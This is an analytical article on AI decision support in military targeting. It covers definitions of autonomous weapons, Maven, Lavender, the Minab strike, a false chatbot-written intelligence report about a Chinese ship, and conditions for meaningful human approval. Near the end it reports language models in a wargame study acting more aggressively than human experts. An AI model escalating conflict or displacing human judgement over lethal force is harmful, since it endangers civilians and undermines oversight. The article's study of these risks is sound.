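A decision support system is software that gives information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Directive 3000.09 doesn't define the term and applies only to weapon systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a similar definition from earlier research, in which a human expert is free to accept or reject what an algorithm suggests. Horowitz has also worked on autonomous weapons policy, as head of the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 directive.

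A program that recommends which buildings to bomb therefore normally falls outside the directive, while a guided bomb with automated target selection falls inside it. This boundary could shift as forces connect more of their equipment. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include related equipment, so a lawyer could argue that a targeting program wired directly to a launcher is part of a weapon system. Just Security expects autonomy to be increasingly built into the network that connects weapons, which would make it harder to apply a policy that treats each weapon system separately.

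The directive requires each service to certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have had training in the system's capabilities and in exercising judgement over the use of force. The service must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions. The directive does not impose the same duty for analysts whose software proposes targets.

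### The Red Cross and China

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons more widely than the Pentagon does. Its 2021 position defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle. The person who activated it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, and the Red Cross regards this as the main problem.

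The organisation wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons if their targets, area and duration of use were limited and a human could intervene. It treats decision support separately and argues that software should help people make decisions about force, not replace them.

China proposed a much narrower definition of lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2018. A weapon meets it only if it is lethal, operates without human control for its entire task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support banning it and still build almost everything that armed forces are developing.

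The three definitions sort the same systems differently:

| System | US directive | Red Cross | China (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes on a tank the crew chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Harpy-type drone that hunts for enemy radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous in a rudimentary form | Not autonomous |
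| Program that ranks buildings for a staff to attack | Normally outside the directive | Decision support | Not autonomous |

An official who promises that a country will never use "autonomous weapons" may therefore be promising very little. None of the definitions covers the program that ranks buildings, although its errors could cause more deaths than a single drone's errors.

### Where software enters the targeting cycle

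The US military revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish the new version. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the latest public edition is from 2018. That edition divides the targeting cycle into six steps.

1. The commander sets objectives and limits, for example to reduce the enemy's supply of shells without damaging the port. A language model can draft this guidance from higher orders. If the draft leaves out the restriction on the port, staff may propose targets there.
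2. Analysts find possible targets and build a file on each. Image recognition flags lorries outside the warehouse, a database links them to an artillery unit and a language model summarises the reports.
3. Planners compare weapons and estimate their effects. Software can calculate which bomb would destroy the warehouse and how many civilians might die. The answer depends on how many people it assumes are nearby, which it may take from the analysts' file.
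4. The commander decides what to attack and assigns forces. Software can rank the targets and match each one with an aircraft. The commander may never look at a target near the bottom of the list.
5. Units plan the strike, confirm the target and attack. Planning software suggests a route, and the bomb's guidance takes over after release. Directive 3000.09 mainly concerns this step.
6. Analysts assess the damage. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike. But if it takes the label "ammunition store" from the original file, it may report a success even though the building held furniture.

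An early error can therefore reach the commander through several documents. The summary, the damage estimate and the ranking may all show the warehouse as holding shells because they rely on the same mistaken label.

The April doctrine envisions a larger role for AI in this cycle. According to Bloomberg, it describes current practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that faster wars and adversaries' advances may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and states that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". These passages come from a chapter on the future and an appendix on past problems, so they show where US planners think targeting is going but don't authorise a particular weapon.

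### Maven, from Fort Bragg to Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known American decision support system for targeting. It combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help staffs identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

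The comparison is impressive but easy to overinterpret. Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 20 people is also one hundredth of 2,000, they may be describing the reduction in staff as a reduction in time, so multiplying the two figures would be unwise. The corps developed its methods largely in exercises, while the cell in Iraq worked in a real war. The count of 20 may also leave out the engineers and data specialists who kept the software running.

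Having fewer people can help or harm judgement. Much staff work is copying coordinates and messages from one system to another, and software that does this reliably removes a source of error. But each person who handles a file might notice that something is wrong with it. The comparison doesn't include the number of misidentified targets, so it can't show which effect was larger.

In 2026 Maven played a large part in the US and Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues write that information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) cite the *Washington Post* as reporting that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.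 Citing Pentagon data, they put the campaign's total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

"Generate and prioritize" could describe very different work. If Claude proposed buildings that no analyst had examined, the staff had to check each one from the beginning. If it ranked targets from files that analysts had prepared over several years, those analysts may already have done much of the checking, with plenty of time to do it. The published totals don't separate these cases.

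The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In the directive's sense, the claim about selection can be true even if software proposed every target in the campaign, because the operator's approval counts as the selection, however closely it follows the recommendation.

Anthropic drew a similar distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. The company's model helped the US military with targeting in Iran. A company can consistently accept decision support and oppose autonomous weapons only if the people who receive the model's recommendations can really reject them.

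### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Israel's Lavender is the most disputed example. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and the officers said a sample check had found about 10% of its identifications wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm the person was a man.

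Israel's military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its systems were tools that helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues take a third position in a footnote citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. They write that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. The dispute may be partly about how many reviews were that short. One officer could have spent 20 seconds on each target during one period of the war while others took much longer. Nobody outside the Israeli military has the records that would show the usual time.

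The two accounts of review time imply very different workloads. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days of eight hours. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, and a team of 20 would need almost four months without a day off. A force that wants to use such a long list quickly has a strong incentive to shorten the reviews.

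But longer reviews wouldn't remove the problem that Kahn and colleagues describe. Someone had to choose the rating above which the program marked a person as a suspect. As with image recognition, a lower threshold produces more names and a larger share of mistaken ones. Even an officer with half an hour to review each name would need to know if a commander had recently lowered the threshold.

Lavender wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions. By every account, people approved the strikes, and pilots or other operators carried them out. The dispute is about whether those people exercised any judgement, which the definitions don't measure.

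### A chatbot summary in a target file

Maven and Lavender are specialised systems with an obvious connection to targeting. An ordinary chatbot can affect a strike too, and users may be less careful with it because they also use it for memos.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a language model on a classified network for a one-page summary of 40 reports about a house where a militia commander is living. Thirty-nine reports concern the commander's visits, and one, from two days earlier, mentions that two families have moved in downstairs. The summary describes the visits accurately but omits the families. A planner uses the summary to estimate likely civilian deaths, and a colonel approves a strike on the house.

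Every sentence in that summary is true, so a reader who checks each one against its source won't find the error, which is that the model left something out. The colonel can't notice the omission from the page alone, and the planner's estimate makes the page look more reliable than it is.

The chatbot is not a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to it. Officials say they don't want people to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but the analyst in this example was only summarising reports, which is a common use of such a tool. A better procedure would have the analyst search all 40 reports for any mention of civilians and attach those passages to the file in full. The model can help with the search, as long as a person also looks through the most recent reports.

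### "A person approves the strike"

Officials often reassure the public by pointing to the person who approves each attack. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person approves every strike.
2. A person who approves a strike exercises judgement about it.
3. So human judgement is preserved, whatever software does earlier in the cycle.

The argument fails because people can clearly approve a strike without exercising judgement about it. A tired officer might press "approve" on every target that appears. The approval still has some value, because it identifies someone who is responsible. Bloomberg reports that the April doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. But holding commanders responsible after a strike does not ensure that anyone exercises judgement before it.

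An approver exercises judgement only if they would probably decide differently when the target is bad. To do this, they need enough time, access to the evidence, the authority to refuse and the competence to recognise a bad target. Having more of one doesn't make up very well for lacking another. An expert with ten seconds may do no better than a novice, who may not know what to look for even with all day to decide.

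#### Time

If one officer had approved all 1,000 targets from the first day against Iran, without sleeping, the officer would have had about 86 seconds for each. Reviewers working around the clock at 20 desks could have taken about 29 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a figure of 5,000 targets in one day, which would leave the same 20 desks less than six minutes per target. Judging whether reviews were hasty therefore requires knowing how many people reviewed the targets and how much work they had done beforehand, as well as the number of targets.

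The average review time can also be misleading. A military airfield that analysts have watched for ten years may need only a check that nothing has changed, while an apartment building added to the list this morning may need hours of review. A sensible commander would set a minimum review time for each kind of target and stop approving new targets when the reviewers fell behind.

Time matters even more if AI initiates actions and people only monitor them, because a strike then goes ahead unless someone objects. An officer who hasn't finished reading can't hold it up by waiting, as they could if it needed their approval.

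#### Access to the evidence

To check whether a recommendation is right, and not merely plausible, an approver needs the original image or report, its date and the reasons for doubt. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to use technologies and data sources that are transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. This requirement does not cover decision support outside a weapon system.

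Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all rely on the same mistaken record. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The targeting reviews failed to catch the mistake partly because the databases still listed the embassy at its old address. No AI was involved, but a language model searching those databases would have found the same old address, and might have reported that several sources confirmed the target.

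#### Authority to refuse

The Belgrade case also shows that doubts about a target aren't enough to prevent a strike. An intelligence officer questioned the target beforehand and told colleagues, but couldn't stop the strike.

An approver has real authority if they can reject a recommendation without asking permission or damaging their career. Most have this authority on paper, but a commander who praises a targeting cell for approving 300 targets a day may discourage a major from holding up the next one. Software can add to this pressure by requiring a written reason for rejecting a target but not for approving one. A force could check for the problem by counting refusals. If a cell has approved 5,000 machine-generated targets in a row, that would suggest its reviewers have stopped checking them, unless the software is extremely accurate.

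#### Competence

The last condition is that the reviewer knows how to judge the evidence. With an image recognition program, they need to know what a score of 0.87 means and whether anyone has tested the program in this terrain. With a language model, they need to know that fluent detail is weak evidence of accuracy and that a summary can be accurate but incomplete. With both, they need to know the subject well enough to notice, for example, that a site with a playground is unlikely to be an ammunition store.

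Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. This is plausible, though the error rates they cite need caution. They come from HalluLens, a test in which language models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The test dates from April 2025, so newer models may do considerably better, and answering short factual questions isn't the same as ranking targets from a military database.

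AI tools change quickly. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release. A reviewer who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to learn where a new one fails a few months later.

Military schools can teach competence directly, and the White House memorandum ordered a curriculum on AI for relevant national security personnel within 120 days. Schools have much less influence over the other conditions, because a course can't add reviewers to a night shift, give an approver access to the original images or make a general welcome bad news. Kahn and colleagues may be right that excessive reliance on automation is mainly a matter of human factors and training, but those human factors include how many people a commander assigns and how much time they get.

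Training can still help indirectly. Instructors can include a few targets they know to be wrong in an exercise, and commanders can practise thanking the officer who rejects one. Reviewers can also learn to recognise when they cannot judge a target. A captain with 40 seconds and no access to the source images should tell the commander that the target has not had a proper review, so that nobody later treats the captain's approval as evidence that it has.

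### The Minab school strike

During the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Bloomberg reports an estimated 120 children killed. The Pentagon announced an investigation a few weeks before it approved the new targeting doctrine in April.

The strike has become part of the argument about AI because US forces were using Maven in the same war. That makes it reasonable to ask whether software contributed, but it isn't evidence that it did. Bloomberg's account doesn't attribute the strike to an AI recommendation or give any findings from the investigation about why the school was hit. This evidence doesn't support citing Minab as proof that AI kills children, or citing the Pentagon's "human in the loop" as proof that AI had nothing to do with the strike.

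The new doctrine doesn't settle the matter either. It contains more on reducing harm to civilians than the previous edition, but the changes may not be a response to Minab. A Joint Staff spokesperson described them as the result of a process that took several years, and Bloomberg found it unclear whether they reflected lessons from Iran.

Investigators could learn a lot by asking about the four conditions. The most important question is probably what information the target file contained about the building and how old it was. They would also need to know whether a program or a person first proposed the target, how long the reviewers had and whether anyone objected. If the file was wrong and every reviewer relied on it, replacing the software with more people wouldn't have been enough to prevent the strike.

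At a congressional hearing on the wider issue on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The analysis of the four conditions supports this warning, which is about approval in general and is not a finding about what happened at Minab.

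### The case for more help from machines

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that autonomous weapons should misidentify targets less often than humans do in battle, and so reduce casualties. He called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis." Work was then vice-chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress against supporting a ban on such weapons.

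One historical case gives him some support. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. That somewhat overstates what the system did. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. Still, the system's data were more accurate than what the crew reported.

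In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's list of places not to strike, but the crew had taken off without loading the list, and a headquarters that received the coordinates didn't notice the match. A computer can compare two sets of coordinates in a fraction of a second and doesn't get tired. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

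This is probably the best use of AI in targeting, because the software checks for reasons not to strike. If it raises a false alarm, a reviewer loses a few minutes. It can still miss things. An automatic check would very likely have helped at Kunduz, where the list was correct. It probably would not have helped at Belgrade, where the databases had the wrong address, but a map from an independent source might have.

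Work's hypothesis is about the error rate, but the number of wrong strikes also depends on how many targets the force considers and how many errors its reviewers catch:

wrong strikes = proposed targets × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

Suppose analysts working by hand propose 100 targets, of which 10% are wrong, and reviewers miss a fifth of the errors. Software then proposes 1,000 targets, of which 4% are wrong. In both cases, the reviewers approve every correct target.

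| Process | Proposed targets | Share wrong | Errors missed | Wrong strikes | Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 | 2.2% |
| Software, careful review | 1,000 | 4% | 20% | 8 | 0.8% |
| Software, hurried review | 1,000 | 4% | 50% | 20 | 2.0% |

With careful review, each strike is less likely to hit the wrong target, as Work says, but the total number of wrong strikes is four times higher. With hurried review, most of the improvement in accuracy disappears and the number of wrong strikes is ten times higher. Whether the extra strikes are worth it depends on what they achieve, such as ending the war sooner. These numbers are invented; with real ones, we could tell whether the software was saving lives. The public figures for Maven cover its speed, its staff and the number of targets, but not the share of proposals that were wrong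 or the share of errors that reviewers missed.

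## Deciding which staff tasks suit a language model

A captain about to ask a chatbot for a summary will rarely know how often it gets that kind of summary wrong. But the captain does know the task, including who will read the summary and how much time there is to check it, and that is often enough to judge whether using the chatbot is sensible or reckless.

### Six questions before opening the tool

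| Question | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| What would an error cost? | A slogan for a unit run | Safety distances on a firing range |
| Can the user verify the answer in time? | Computer code with a test ready to run | A summary of 300 pages, due in ten minutes |
| Can anyone undo the result? | A draft agenda | An order to units that are about to move |
| Can the user open the sources? | A regulation on the user's own network | A report the user has no clearance to read |
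| May this information go into this tool? | Published doctrine | Medical records |
| Who answers for the result? | The officer who signs the memo | Nobody, because three offices each wrote a part |

The question about data or the one about responsibility can rule out a task by itself. If a rule keeps the information out of the tool, the task is unsuitable however harmless an error would be. The other four questions have to be weighed against each other. For example, nobody can verify a list of suggested names for an exercise, but the task may still suit a language model because a bad name does almost no harm.

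Verifying an output means checking it against evidence from outside the tool that produced it, so asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count. Some outputs are much quicker to check than to produce. For example, a clerk can compare a tidied paragraph with the original in a minute. Summaries are harder to check than they look, because finding what was left out means reading the full source, which the summary was meant to save the user from doing.

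How easily an error can be reversed is separate from how much it costs, though the two are easy to confuse. An error in a budget request may involve millions of dollars, but the staff has months to correct it. A message that sends a convoy down the wrong road may affect only four lorries, but the staff may have just ten minutes to correct it.

Published guides cover parts of this list. In January 2023 a lawyer, Aleksandr Tiulkanov, drew a popular flowchart that UNESCO reprinted in a guide to ChatGPT for universities. Its first question is whether it matters if the output is true. If it does, the user needs the expertise to verify the output and must be willing to take full responsibility for any mistakes they miss. Australia's 2023 guidance for civil servants had two "golden rules": officials must be able to explain and take ownership of their advice, and they should assume that anything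 they type into a public tool could become public. The Marine Corps message on GenAI.mil focuses on data. The US Army's ordinary risk management method, which units use before live-fire exercises, rates each hazard by its probability and severity. A staff could apply it to a chatbot with little change.

None of these puts much weight on reversibility or on access to the sources. A common military version of the test might help, but the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is best placed to write one, had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to congressional auditors cited by Military Times. Six of the ten defence organisations the auditors surveyed said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the department's AI principles.

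### Time saved against errors missed

A user can combine several of these questions in one comparison. A language model is worth using for a task if

time saved > chance of an error × chance that nobody catches it × cost of an uncaught error

The time saved is what remains after subtracting the time the user spends checking the output. The table below uses invented numbers and converts everything into staff hours so that gains and losses can be compared. In one column, a sergeant gives a chatbot a list of a soldier's achievements and asks for an award citation. In the other, an analyst asks a chatbot to work out what a foreign ship is carrying and writes a report from the answer.

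| | Award citation | Intelligence report |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Chance of a serious error | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that nobody catches it | 10% | 20% |
| Cost of an uncaught error | 5 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Expected loss | 0.1 hours | 200 hours |
| Net result | Gain of 0.9 hours | Loss of 196 hours |

Using the chatbot for the intelligence report is a bad idea, even though it makes fewer errors and saves more time there than on the certificate. The sergeant knows the soldier and will probably notice an invented deployment. If the sergeant misses it, someone has to reissue the certificate. An uncaught error in the intelligence report might lead commanders to launch ships and aircraft. The analyst would break even only if no more than one report in 5,000 contained an uncaught error.

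Better checking can make the chatbot worth using. Suppose the analyst spends half an hour finding the cargo in the ship's own documents, which cuts the chance of missing an error from 20% to 1%. The expected loss falls to 10 hours, still more than the 3.5 hours the chatbot now saves. If a specialist in nuclear exports spends another hour on the same documents and cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to one hour and the chatbot saves 2.5. It is now worth using, though it saves much less time than the analyst hoped.

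This comparison overstates the loss the tool adds, because it assumes that people working by hand make no mistakes. Crispin Burke, the retired helicopter pilot, writes in Small Wars Journal that his first award for a change of station arrived two years late and was another officer's citation with Burke's name in it. A fairer comparison subtracts the expected loss from manual work from the chatbot's expected loss. If analysts without the tool made serious errors in 3% of reports, and reviewers missed a fifth of them, the expected loss by hand would be 120 hours and the chatbot would add only 80. If the chatbot's error rate then fell to 2%, it would be worth using even if it saved no time.

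A user's own experience is a poor guide to rare errors. Suppose that one chatbot task in 10,000 leads to a serious error that nobody catches. A person who does one such task every working day would average one error in about 40 years. If half a million people use these tools daily, as James Mazol estimated, the force would have about 50 such errors a day, even though nearly all of those users would never have had one.

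Using a chatbot can have drawbacks even when it makes no errors. Burke thinks language models excel at proofreading awards and evaluations, but he warns against using them for counselling, in which a leader tells a subordinate how they are doing. Some subordinates would rather have no feedback than a chatbot's, even if the content were right, and a leader who hands over all such work makes them feel that they aren't a priority. In his experience, ChatGPT can produce a 70% product from nothing in seconds, but it is most useful for finishing a product that is already at 95%. For an award, that would mean the sergeant writes down what the soldier did and why it mattered, and the model fixes the grammar.

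### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, staff across its armed forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September and based on four unnamed sources.

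An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on a ship's cargo manifest. The reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot used public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable.

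Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials found the mistake in the report. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, they went back to the original data and noticed inconsistencies in how the report identified the cargo. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and another said it "almost started a war". The second claim is much harder to assess, and Perfil cautions that there isn't enough public evidence to know whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

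#### What remains uncertain

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the ship's name and the exact date aren't public. It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* suggested it might have been GenAI.mil but could not confirm this. The models on that platform are cleared only for unclassified work, so if the analyst did use it, they should not have given it secret intelligence.

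Accounts of CNN's story differ on how the secret intelligence reached the chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst entered it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence in government holdings. If the chatbot could search those holdings, it was probably a government tool. If the analyst pasted the material into a commercial chatbot, that was a serious security breach in addition to the false report.

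It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* says it invented the cargo details, while Perfil says it misinterpreted the materials. An invented item would have been easy to catch, because it wouldn't appear in the manifest. A misreading is harder to catch, because a reader could find the right line in the manifest and still draw the wrong conclusion. Many goods that a nuclear programme needs, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, also have ordinary industrial uses.

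The US military has not publicly confirmed or denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* attributes the account of the ship to the Department of War, which would be official confirmation. This looks like a mistake, because other coverage traces the story to CNN's sources. None of this coverage mentions a correction by CNN.

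Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they say Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false intelligence. CNN identifies the command only as the origin of the reporting on the manifest. The letter relies on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the episode.

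### Where a check could have stopped it

If CNN's account is right, the false claim passed through at least six stages before someone stopped it.

1. The analyst chose a question. Asking what the ship was carrying invited a conclusion. The analyst could have asked the chatbot to quote every line of the manifest that mentioned machinery, metals or chemicals, and then read those lines.
2. The analyst or the software supplied secret material. If the tool was a commercial one, the data rules alone should have ended the matter here.
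3. The answer came back. This was the cheapest place to catch the error, because the analyst could have opened the manifest and looked for the item. If the item was there, a specialist could have said what it was for.
4. AI turned the answer into a report. Reformatting adds no evidence, but it can remove signs of doubt, such as the wording of the original question. A line in the report naming the person who had read the manifest would have helped, since the analyst would have had to leave it blank or go and read it.
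5. The command released the report. A second analyst could have asked for the evidence behind the main claim. TechRadar notes that there is no information on what verification took place.
6. Planners received it and began to prepare an interception. They could have asked for the manifest before assigning aircraft. They could also have asked whether any other source supported the claim, remembering that ten offices holding copies of one report still have only one report.
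7. Officials looked again just before the boarding. This check worked.

If each of the first six checks had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, only about one error in 64 would have reached the last stage. Real checks are much less independent, because a reviewer who sees a tidy report in the usual format may assume that someone else has read the sources. Time pressure makes this assumption more tempting. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some officials told CNN that AI was pushing analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that one source said hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

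The check also came after the military had committed people and aircraft, so an official who wanted to stop had to interrupt an operation already under way. If the check had come at the third stage, the analyst would only have had to delete a paragraph.

### Was a chatbot the wrong tool?

Justin Lynch, senior director for defence at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, thinks the analyst used the wrong tool. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it was a chatbot, not an autonomous weapon or a specialised targeting system, and that it "probably shouldn't have been used in the way" it was. He advises teaching people and their leaders when to use particular kinds of AI and when not to, and doesn't conclude that language models are too dangerous for defence.

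Lynch is right that a chatbot's answer was a very poor basis for boarding a ship. A specialised tool might have matched each item on the manifest against a list of controlled goods, and its makers could have measured how often it was wrong.

But a specialised tool wouldn't have made the later checks unnecessary. Staff involved in the Minab school strike apparently relied too much on Maven, even though it was built for targeting. The Western Journal summarises a Bloomberg report which said that investigators in the Pentagon's internal review found that outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and overreliance on Maven had contributed to the strike. The report goes further than Bloomberg's earlier account, but it is based on descriptions from officials involved in the review, not on the review itself.

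The same article quotes Tyler Saltsman, who argues that general models are poorly suited to some military work because they lack training in doctrine and terminology. His company, EdgeRunner AI, sells small models trained for military use, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Such training could help a model handle abbreviations and the format of an order, but it wouldn't supply facts such as the contents of a particular container.

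The analyst's mistake was probably less in choosing a chatbot than in treating its answer as a finding. The answer could reasonably have served as a lead, meaning a reason to look further. A chatbot could have been useful for translating the manifest or finding the lines worth reading.

### Why rare things need more evidence

False alarms like those that swamped the desert vehicle detector make up a larger share of a tool's flags as its target gets rarer. Suppose one cargo ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and a screening tool flags 99% of the ships that do and 1% of the ships that don't. A flagged ship is only about 1% likely to be carrying the parts, because the tool wrongly flags about 100 ships for each one it correctly flags. Many people would call this tool 99% accurate and conclude that the likelihood is 99%.

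Of a million ships, 100 carry the parts, and the tool flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 ships. So about 1% of the flagged ships (99 of 10,098) carry the parts.

The calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of true cases flagged ÷ share of false cases flagged)

The odds are 1 to 9,999 before the flag and about 1 to 101 after it, because the flag multiplies them by 99. If further tests are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a second flag raises the probability to about 50% and a third raises it to 99%. Asking the same chatbot three times isn't three independent tests. An inspection record from the last port might count as a second test, as long as its author hadn't seen the chatbot's answer.

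The ship the analyst was looking at in spring 2026 probably wasn't chosen at random. Special Operations Command Pacific already had reporting on it, perhaps because someone suspected it. If one in 100 ships that attract such attention carries nuclear parts, a flag from the same tool would raise the probability to 50%. The probability therefore depends heavily on why the ship came to the analyst's attention. But an analyst who tells the chatbot that the ship is suspicious, and then treats its answer as independent support, has counted the same suspicion twice.

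A 1% chance of nuclear components is still about a hundred times the starting probability. That would easily justify a day of a specialist's time, and perhaps a satellite photograph, but not sending armed people aboard a Chinese ship.

### Experiments with planning

In one respect, planning suits a language model better than identifying cargo does. A staff normally prepares several courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses, and expects to argue about them, so it can reject a bad option before anyone acts on it.

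In *COA-GPT* (2024), Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory tested whether language models could draft courses of action. They gave GPT-4 models a mission, a description of the terrain and forces, and some military doctrine. The models produced courses of action within seconds and revised them when a person asked for changes. The researchers then ran the plans in a military version of the video game StarCraft II, in which friendly troops had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The language models' plans scored higher than those of programs that had learned the game through trial and error, but led to more friendly losses.

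A commander might reject the higher-scoring plan for that reason. The experiment also compared software only with other software, so it doesn't show that the plans were better than a human staff's. A real staff has to work out where every unit is and how far it can shoot, which the computer already knows in a game. A wrong guess about either can be hard to notice in a fluent plan.

The US Air Force has compared people and machines in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during an operation, solved problems with and without software that recommended courses of action. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said the software produced ten options in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that the software's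 options weren't necessarily all viable. For example, a plan might rely on a sensor that wouldn't work in the expected weather.

The Air Force reported much better results from a later experiment in the series. The software was up to 90% faster than the usual methods, and 97% of the best system's recommendations were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and only 48% of those options met the same standard.

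| DASH results | Time | Options | Share viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as reported in September 2025 | About 16 minutes | 3 | Not reported |
| Software, as reported in September 2025 | About 10 seconds | 10 | Not all |
| People, later experiment | About 19 minutes | Not reported | 48% |
| Best software, later experiment | Up to 90% faster | Not reported | 97% |

These figures make a fairly strong case for using such software. A hurried commander who picked one option at random would get an unsound one about half the time if people had produced the options, and 3% of the time if the best software had. The commander would still need someone to check the software's options, because if each of ten has an independent 97% chance of being sound, there is about a one in four chance that at least one is unsound.

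There are reasons to discount the results somewhat. The 97% figure comes from the best system, which the Air Force could identify only after the test, and the service was assessing its own programme. The companies had also built their software for these problems, so DASH provides little evidence about what happens when a major asks a general chatbot for a plan. If anything, it supports Lynch's preference for specialised tools.

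#### Wargames against human players

Wargames test a different skill, judging how people will behave in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI's language models simulate the same players. The models and the experts agreed considerably on the general response but differed on many individual actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, depending on the model and its setup. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the simulated players were implausibly harmonious.

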